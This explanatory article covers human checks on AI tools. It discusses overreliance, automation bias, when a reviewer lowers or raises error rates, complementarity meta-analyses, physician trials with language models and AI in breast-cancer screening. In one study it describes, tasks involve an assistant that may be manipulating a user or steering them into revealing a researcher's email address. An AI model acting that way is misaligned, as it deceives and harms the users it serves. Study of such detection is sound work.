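# Keeping a human check on AI tools, and the overreliance that follows when it is removed

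## What it means to keep a person checking an AI tool

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must judge an AI system's output before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare offices use AI tools this way, and lawmakers often count on the person to catch the tool's mistakes. Other AI tools do work that a trained person used to do, and nobody with that training looks at the result. Research on what the person adds, and on what goes wrong without one, grew out of older research on autopilots, control rooms and other automation.

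Suppose an AI tool has marked a suspicious spot on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The radiologist, who has read thousands of such images, can examine the spot, compare it with the woman's earlier images and conclude that the mark is wrong. No result goes out until she has decided. Now suppose an office worker needs a picture for a leaflet, which her employer used to pay an illustrator to make. She uses a text-to-image generator, software that produces pictures from written descriptions, and pastes the result into the leaflet. She can tell whether she likes the picture, but she may well not notice that the shadows fall in two directions or that the colours will turn muddy in print. An illustrator would probably see both problems at once. The picture's polish is also little evidence that it is free of such errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,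 2026) describes general-purpose AI systems that create photorealistic images but still struggle to reason about physical space.

A bad leaflet does far less damage than a missed cancer, and many pictures don't need an expert. But the cases also differ because the hospital has someone who can catch an error before it has any effect, and the office may not.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in which hospital clinicians go from making decisions to reviewing AI output, acting as the "final filter" before it reaches the patient. This arrangement depends on people reviewing consistently and well, and AHRQ cautions that they don't always do so.

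### Checking before, during and after

The phrase "human in the loop" is used for several different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026) note that computer scientists apply it both to a worker who labels training data and to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The labeller shapes the system before it makes decisions about anyone, and the manager may never change an outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term for building human oversight directly into an AI decision process, and adds that people frequently invoke it as a safeguard. The sense that matters for safety is narrower still. It requires the tool's output to be held until a person has checked it, so a scan result waits if the radiologist is away.

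When a person monitors an AI tool with the power to intervene, the tool's output takes effect unless that person stops it. If the person fails to check, a harmful output goes ahead, whereas an output that needed approval would only be delayed. Policy documents often call this kind of monitoring "human on the loop", and datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, lists it as a separate approach. The safety driver in a self-driving car has this role. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

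In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recounts the Tempe case and uses "human oversight" for both waiting and monitoring, as long as at least one person watches the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. It distinguishes this from reviewing samples, in which staff look at a selection of decisions that have already taken effect. Sampling makes sense for a welfare office that makes more decisions than its staff could read. It can reveal that a system treats one group badly and prompt a repair, but it comes too late to protect a person whose benefits stopped last month, and an error outside the sample may never be found. Under full automation, nobody looks at individual decisions before or after they take effect.

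### What the checker needs

Assigning a person to check an AI tool is easier than making sure she can stop its errors. To do that, she needs the skill to judge the tool's output, evidence about the case that doesn't come from the tool, enough time to review the output, and the authority to reject it.

A person checking an AI tool needs to be skilled at judging that tool's output, and seniority doesn't guarantee this. IBM's Watson for Oncology made some unsafe treatment recommendations for cancer patients. According to the EDPS, the system's providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. Anyone who plans to give a less qualified person the same role should be concerned that qualified cancer doctors had these difficulties.

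The mammogram and the woman's earlier images give the radiologist independent evidence. The tool's own explanation is weaker evidence because it may share the tool's mistake. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. When an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-read explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

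The first thing reviewers lose is often time, partly because organisations buy these tools to save it. Content moderators for social media companies have only seconds to assess material that an automated system has flagged. Reviewers can also lose the authority to overrule the tool, which is harder to notice. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal right to change the category, but in some offices local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. In England in 2020 an algorithm from the exams regulator, Ofqual, gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

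The EDPS uses a slightly different list, taken from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions". It treats expertise and time separately. Most of this matches the four needs above, but intentions are an addition. Under Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and staff were responsible for validating the resulting debt notices. Performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. One could describe this as a failure of authority, since a right to refuse is worth little if using it makes staff miss their targets. The EDPS holds that staff had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but that the targets had distorted their motives. On either reading,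 skill, evidence, time and authority make a check possible but don't ensure that anyone carries it out.

### Degrees of replacement

Replacement means using an AI tool in place of a person with the relevant skill, so that no qualified person judges the output. The office worker's leaflet is a clear case. Many other cases fall between the leaflet and the radiologist.

In European breast screening, two readers usually judge each mammogram. A screening programme could give one of the two readings to an AI tool, and researchers have tested this in trials. A qualified person would still check every image, but the programme would lose the second human opinion. How useful that opinion was depends on how the two readers worked. The EDPS distinguishes a sequence, in which one person reviews another's decision, from a parallel arrangement, in which two people judge separately and neither knows the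 other's conclusion, so neither can influence the other. If the remaining radiologist sees the AI tool's mark before forming her own view, she loses some of that independence.

A programme could go further and have radiologists read only the images that the tool rates as risky, while the tool clears the rest without human review. Safety then depends on how well the tool sorts the images, because no radiologist sees a cancer that it rates as low risk. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand unusual cases over to people. A system may not detect that it is operating outside its competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on.

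At the far end are tools used with no expert anywhere in the process, as with the image generator.

An organisation chart may not show where a tool falls on this scale. If a person approves whatever the tool produces, the result is the same as if she weren't there. Some scholars call it "quasi-automation" when people formally decide but the system's recommendation steers them. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began to use a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating. When operators rely this heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight accordingly.

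It's hard to tell from agreement alone whether a human check is only nominal. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the officers approved recommendations without really checking them, but a perfect checker would also agree 95% of the time if the system were right that often. To judge the check, one would need to know whether the 5% of recommendations that officers rejected were the mistaken ones.

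A check that exists only in name can also be worse than openly having none, because the person assigned to it can be blamed for failures. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating the people involved.

### Kinds of error

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed research on how people work with automation. They defined *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, *misuse* as overreliance, and *disuse* as neglecting or underusing automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse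 with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits.

Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the target condition is. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that a tool flags all 5 of them along with 5% of the healthy women. That makes 5 correct flags and about 50 false ones. A reader who learns that about 10 in every 11 flags are wrong will be tempted to dismiss the next one, even though the tool hasn't missed any cancers.

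Their fourth category, *abuse*, covers designers and managers who automate a task without due regard for how this affects human performance, and so leave the operator with whatever the machine can't do. This category fits replacement best, because the office worker didn't decide that her firm could manage without an illustrator.

Later research on AI has mostly kept these ideas under plainer names. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI output that a proper check would have rejected. For example, the tool clears a mammogram with a visible tumour, and the radiologist clears it too. The definition excludes errors that a proper check would have missed, because some cancers don't show on the image and no reader can fairly be blamed for those. The office worker who prints a picture that any illustrator would have sent back is also overrelying, although she had no way to know it. *Under-reliance*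 is the opposite error, rejecting or ignoring an output that is right, as when the radiologist dismisses a correct mark because the last ten were false.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI tool's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, case by case. For example, a radiologist overrules a false mark on one image and acts on a true one on the next. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that a high rate of agreement with an accurate system doesn't qualify, since a user who accepts every output will also have a high rate. Like Lee and See before them, they distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A hurried clinician may rely on a tool she doesn't much trust.

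*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A radiologist shows it when she thinks an image looks normal but changes her mind after seeing that the AI marked it as abnormal, without finding anything new. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into crucial and even obvious errors. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. After the AI has correctly cleared a thousand images, for example, the radiologist may only glance at the next one it clears.

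People who rely too much on a tool can make two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following the tool's wrong advice, such as calling a healthy woman back because it marked a harmless shadow that also appears in her earlier images. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as a tumour in an unmarked part of the image.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target and respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they were told that it could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no alert, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the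 six on average, against 0.18 for the students who worked without one. On six other events it recommended something that the instruments on the same screen contradicted, and the students still followed it 3.92 times out of six on average. The participants were undergraduates with a demanding second task, so the exact rates wouldn't carry over to pilots or radiologists.

In the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. The aid caused errors that would rarely have occurred otherwise, but its users still did better overall. If its failures had been rarer and more serious, it could easily have done more harm than good.

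The central question is therefore when a human check reduces harm and when it only appears to. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, EU rules keep inserting people into automated processes as safeguards, but these people may provide only the appearance of oversight. Finding out whether a check reduces harm requires comparing the errors that occur with the person in place to those that occur when the tool works alone, because a signature on a form can't show this.

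## When a human check improves on the AI alone

To compare a checked tool with the same tool working alone, one has to count the wrong outputs that the person puts right and the right outputs that she spoils. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the chance that the person corrects an output that is wrong, and *o* the chance that she overturns an output that is right. The errors she lets through make up *e* × (1 − *c*) of all outputs, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − *e*) × *o*. The error rate after the check is the sum of the two:

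*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*

This is lower than *e* only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*, which means the person has to correct more outputs than she spoils. A decent tool is right far more often than it is wrong, so she has many more chances to spoil an output than to correct one.

An equally careful human check can improve a weaker tool and make a stronger one worse. For example, a checker might correct half of a tool's wrong outputs and overturn 2% of its right ones. If the tool has a 5% error rate, then in 10,000 outputs she corrects 250 of the 500 wrong ones and spoils 190 of the 9,500 right ones. That leaves 440 errors, so the error rate falls to 4.4%. If the tool has a 1% error rate, she corrects 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and spoils 198 of the 9,900 right ones. That leaves 248 errors, so the error rate rises to about 2.5%.

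This checker breaks even with a tool whose error rate is about 3.8% (*o* / (*o* + *c*)). To improve on the 1% tool while still catching half of its errors, she would have to overturn no more than about 1 in 200 of its correct outputs.

In practice *c* and *o* probably differ from one tool to the next. A very good tool's few remaining errors may be hard for anyone to spot, which lowers *c*. A checker who knows the tool's record may overturn fewer of its answers, which lowers *o*, but she may also look less carefully. A hospital that upgrades its tool therefore can't assume that its existing check still works.

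### When some errors cost more

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. If each error the checker corrects is *k* times as bad as each error she introduces, the check reduces harm when *k* × *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*. With the 1% tool, *k* must be above about 4. If the 50 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 198 new ones were healthy patients sent for another scan, many people would accept the check even though it more than doubles the number of errors.

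A check can also do more harm than good while lowering the error rate, if some errors are worse than others. In the example of the 5% tool, suppose that all 250 corrected errors were false alarms. Of the 190 new errors, 171 are false alarms and 19 are cancers that the tool had found and the checker dismissed. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the check has removed 250 units of harm and added 551. The error rate has still fallen from 5% to 4.4%, so judging the check requires separate counts of misses and false alarms.

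### Why the person and the tool must make different mistakes

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a hypothetical AI tool that detects 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans, while radiologists detect 90%. He disagrees with people who would replace the radiologists with the tool, because a radiologist will find some of the nodules it missed. His argument is stronger the more of those missed nodules radiologists find.

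The tool misses 50 of 1,000 nodules. Suppose a radiologist's mistakes are independent of the tool's, so she is as likely to find a nodule the tool missed as any other. She finds 45 of the 50, leaving 5 undetected. Another radiologist, checking the same 50 separately, finds only a fifth of them, leaving 40 undetected.

If an AI tool finds 950 of 1,000 nodules, one radiologist might find 855 of those and 45 of the 50 that the tool missed, while another might find 890 and 10. Both find 900 in total, so a test of each radiologist's own accuracy would not show a hospital which of them is the better checker. The hospital would have to test them on scans that the tool gets wrong.

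A radiologist and an AI tool can make the same mistakes for two reasons. Some nodules are hard for any reader to spot because they are faint or lie against a blood vessel. The radiologist may also look less closely at a scan that the tool has already cleared, as the section on why people stop checking explains. Reading the scan before seeing the tool's result protects her from its influence, but it doesn't make the difficult nodules easier to spot.

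Independence helps less with false alarms. Suppose the tool and the radiologist each wrongly flag 5% of healthy scans, independently, and the hospital follows up every scan that either flags. The hospital would then follow up nearly 10% of healthy people. To lower that number, someone has to dismiss some of the flags, and any flag they dismiss might have been correct.

### What experiments have found

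Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scoring, the paper pooled their results as differences in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people without it, but 0.23 below whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

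This evidence applies to human checks because in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. When participants identified birds in photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When they tried to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone only 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%.

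Because *e* was 27% in both tasks, the different outcomes must come from *c* and *o*. The bird participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to bring the error rate down from 27% to 10%. The hotel participants introduced more errors than they corrected, and must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. This fits both results but remains a hypothesis.

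Most of the AI in those experiments sorted or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of them in the earlier set, and found the same pattern. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, and 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured how well the AI did by itself. An experiment without that measurement can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on the AI.

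AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The shortfall shrank to 0.20 but didn't disappear when they left out unusual experiments. Results also varied widely between experiments, so a particular hospital or bank can't tell from the average how much its own check helps.

#### Physicians with a language model

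Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, clearly show the gap between what a tool can do and what its users achieve with it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, as well as their usual reference sources, while the other half had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

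The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial doesn't establish that the 50 doctors held back a superior machine, because the 92% comes from three runs on the same six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined. The physicians wrote their own prompts, so many of them may never have seen an answer that good. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the information in each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. And since nobody asked the physicians to approve or reject a finished answer, the trial didn't measure *c* or *o*. It did show that physicians with access to a strong tool may get little of its benefit.

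In later trials, AI assistance helped physicians, at least on test cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians at the same three institutions on open-ended questions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of simulated consultations with AI and 62% without it, after statistical adjustment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the literature and concludes that AI has improved clinicians' performance in bounded detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about open-ended diagnosis rests only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the simulated consultations are evidence against it.

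The least experienced users gained the most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. But it is hard to call these students a check on the model. If none of their classmates could diagnose the case unaided, they probably had little basis for rejecting a wrong diagnosis from the model.

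Evidence from real patients is more modest. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, there was little room for improvement. Like the trials on test cases, this one compared clinicians with and without AI, so it did not test whether the clinicians made the AI safer.

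Doctors can also lose a tool's benefit by giving it too little weight. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the two were correlated. The first mistake leads a radiologist to overturn too many correct outputs, and the second makes her too confident when she and the tool agree.

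#### A test on cases the AI got wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the AI's errors. They tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about 420 members of the public on factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and detecting deceptive behaviour. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time.

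On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right. People got half of all the questions right, so this figure would have been about 15% if their mistakes had been independent of the AI's. Of the questions the AI got wrong, people got fewer than a third right. Somebody who knew in advance which questions to give to people could have raised accuracy to about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried to choose them by comparing how confident the person and the AI were, and reached 69.3%. That is 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, too small a gain for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

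For questions on which the AI was unsure, they also showed new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% for people without help to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the AI got right, where help raised human accuracy by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, so the results don't clearly show that people added anything to the AI's answers. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

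The participants weren't experts, and specialists might have caught more. But the AI's confidence was low on these questions, so they are the ones a sensible organisation would send to a person.

### How researchers measure reliance

A person who checks an AI's outputs changes the team's accuracy by the number of errors she corrects minus the number of right answers she spoils. Very different checkers can therefore reach the same score. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. Someone who accepts every output without checking it scores 90, and so does someone who corrects 5 of the 10 errors but overturns 5 right answers.

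The difference appears when the tool gets worse, for instance because the hospital has bought a new scanner whose images the tool handles badly. If the tool's accuracy falls to 70%, so does the first person's score. The second would score about 81% if she kept correcting wrong outputs and overturning right ones at the same rates.

Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them. Some experiments also recorded how often people agreed with the AI, or how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither number reveals whether the advice was right. To find out, most researchers now have participants answer on their own first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. The informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

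| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person switched to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person kept her right first answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person switched to wrong advice (overreliance) |

Researchers calculate two shares from these counts. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. The person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so the second score shows her overreliance even if her accuracy is high.

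These measures leave out cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong, although a proper check might have revealed the error. They may also overstate how independent people are at work, where the tool's output is often on the screen from the start. Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people in a study of skin diagnosis deferred to the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so the published rates may not apply to trained staff.

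Outside the laboratory, the right answer is often unknown for weeks or months, but how often a person agrees with a tool can sometimes expose a problem before then. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is only 95% accurate. If 5 of the 100 results are wrong, a radiologist who rejects only 1 has accepted at least 4 wrong ones.

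### Repair the collaboration or divide the cases

One response to this evidence is to improve how people work with the AI. Goh and colleagues suggest training clinicians to write better prompts, or building good prompts into the software. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial that built on their result by testing a version of GPT-4 customised to work through a diagnosis with a clinician. The bird experiment is the best argument for this approach, because it shows that people can sometimes improve greatly on an AI's accuracy. Where they don't, the way they work with the tool may be at fault.

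A change can raise average accuracy without improving the human check. Explanations, for example, have had mixed results. In the 2024 meta-analysis they made no significant difference, while in *AutoAnalysis* people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output. In the study that Zewe describes, non-experts judging whether moles were cancerous became more accurate with every kind of explanation, but largely by deferring to a good model, which could weaken their ability to catch its errors. They deferred most when a language model explained the result in plain words. Primary care clinicians, who had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases, resisted wrong advice and did best with a prediction alone.

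The alternative is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, a hospital should assign most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Handing some of a tool's cases to a person reduces total errors only if the person's error rate on those cases is lower than the tool's. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them fall among the 100 cases on which it is least certain. A person who takes over those 100 cases and gets 20 wrong brings the total down to 40. But if the tool's certainty were unrelated to its errors, those 100 cases would contain only about 5 of them, and a person who got 10 wrong would raise the total to about 55.

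Direct evidence for dividing work between people and AI is still thin. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but far too uncertain to rule out a loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the labour, whether they compared the combination with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI alone. They stress that this comparison was exploratory and that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

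In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI couldn't indicate which deception tasks to hand over to people, because its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This worked for some long reading questions but failed on every deception task in the subset they tested. In one of these tasks, an assistant might have been manipulating a user who had asked about gardening. The AI produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

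The same experiment suggests a better way to divide cases. In one set of conversations, people noticed when an assistant was steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, which the AI missed. The AI noticed suspicious links that people missed. An organisation that found such a pattern in its own work could assign cases by type instead of by the tool's confidence. But these examples rest on small numbers, and a pattern found with one model may not hold for the next.

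Dividing cases has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't include. No person checks the cases left to the AI, and the errors it makes with great confidence are the most likely to go unchecked. An organisation may also need a person on every case for legal or ethical reasons, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such settings it makes sense to ask only whether AI improves on the person alone.

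Checking every output makes most sense where people are better than the tool or know things it doesn't, as with the bird photographs. Where the tool is clearly better on average, as with the hotel reviews, letting people overrule it on every case is likely to add errors, and their time would be better spent on the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. If nothing predicts which cases those are, dividing the work this way won't help either. A hospital can find out which situation it is in by having its own staff judge cases with known answers, including many that the tool got wrong.

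## Cancer screening: how much of the reading can be handed to AI

European breast screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram, so a programme can remove one human reading, or both for some women, and count the cancers it finds or misses as a result. Researchers have done this with hundreds of thousands of women, so breast screening has some of the best evidence on how much human checking an AI tool can replace.

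Under this practice, known as double reading, each reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Arbitration is a further human decision on images where the readers disagree or where one of them proposes a recall. In Germany, two radiologists usually read independently, and if either finds an image suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). British practice varies. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied one London centre that arbitrates only disagreements and another that arbitrates every proposed recall.

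The second reader looks for cancers that the first one missed, and arbitration keeps the two readers' false alarms from adding up. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews a German simulation that left arbitration out and counted a woman as recalled if either the AI or a single radiologist flagged her. The group's recall rate, already unusually high at about 13%, could have risen to as much as 25%.

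AI can enter this process at several points:

| Arrangement | Who reads the images before arbitration | What the AI can bring about without a person's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an aid | The usual readers, with the AI's marks on screen | Nothing |
| AI as an extra reader | Two people and the AI | It can send an image to arbitration |
| AI sets the number of readers | One person for most women, two for those at highest risk | It can remove the second human reading |
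| AI as the second reader | One person and the AI | It can send an image to arbitration |
| AI as a filter | Nobody for low-risk images, two people for the rest | It can clear a woman |

### Computer-aided detection before deep learning

Long before the current AI tools, many American clinics used software called computer-aided detection to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. A radiologist looked at every image and could ignore any mark, so the human check was complete.

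Computer-aided detection did little good in screening mammography. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) found that clinics that adopted the software recalled more healthy women without clearly finding more cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) found that the software did not improve accuracy after screening moved from film to digital images.

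The number of false marks helps to explain this. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which the software placed 1.59 false marks per woman. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 1,600 false marks, while a British programme might find about 8 cancers. A radiologist who takes the marks seriously will recall many healthy women. Her skill can limit the harm from poor software, but the software is useful only if it leads her to cancers she would have missed. The Google tool that Warren and colleagues tested placed 0.12 false marks per healthy woman, about a thirteenth as many.

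### AI as an aid or an extra reader

Newer tools have done better as aids, but the evidence is limited. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. Sossavi and colleagues pooled two other studies and estimated a 31% gain in detection, but the margin of error ran from a 10% loss to a 91% gain. Both of the pooled studies compared results from before and after the clinics adopted AI, so other changes at the clinics could account for some of the difference.

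AI used as an aid or an extra reader doesn't reduce the number of human readings, but an extra reader does show which cancers people and AI each miss. A programme needs to know this before it removes any human reader. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added the AI tool Transpara to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. If the AI gave an image its top risk score, the image went to the consensus conference even when both radiologists had cleared it.

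The radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI found 10 more. Adding the AI also meant that the consensus conference discussed 861 more women and recalled 149 more, or about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists had found. On its own it found 102 of the 115, compared with 88 for the average radiologist, so it was a better single reader than most of the radiologists but no better than two of them together.

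The AI and the radiologists also missed different kinds of cancer. Nine of the 10 cancers that only the AI found were invasive (grown into the surrounding tissue), and all nine resembled luminal A cancer, which usually grows slowly. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to prove that the AI is worse at finding aggressive cancers, and it did about as well as the average radiologist on fast-growing types overall. But comparing only the number of cancers found leaves out how aggressive they were, which matters to the patient.

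ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared several arrangements on the same images. According to Sossavi and colleagues, two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women, two radiologists plus AI found 4.84, one radiologist plus AI found 4.70, and AI without either radiologist found 4.43. Even in the AI-only arrangement, people decided which women to recall, because images that the AI flagged went to a consensus discussion. The result therefore supports letting AI choose which images people discuss, but not letting it decide recalls alone.

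### One radiologist for most women

MASAI is the largest randomised trial in this field. In its AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most women's examinations. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and saw the AI's marks only on those scored 8 or 9. Two radiologists read those scored 10, with the AI's marks on screen. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

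Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to an AI group or a control group. Radiologists did 44.2% less screen reading for the AI group and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez describes, had shown a smaller gain in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance.

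Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them exposes her to treatment she didn't need. The researchers therefore chose the number of interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Many of them are fast-growing, and some were already visible on the image that the readers cleared.

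*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026), reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio between the rates is 0.88. Several headlines, such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presented this as a finding that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%.

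The trial didn't establish a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference was about 82 women against about 93, which chance could easily produce. The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* therefore calls the reduction nonsignificant.

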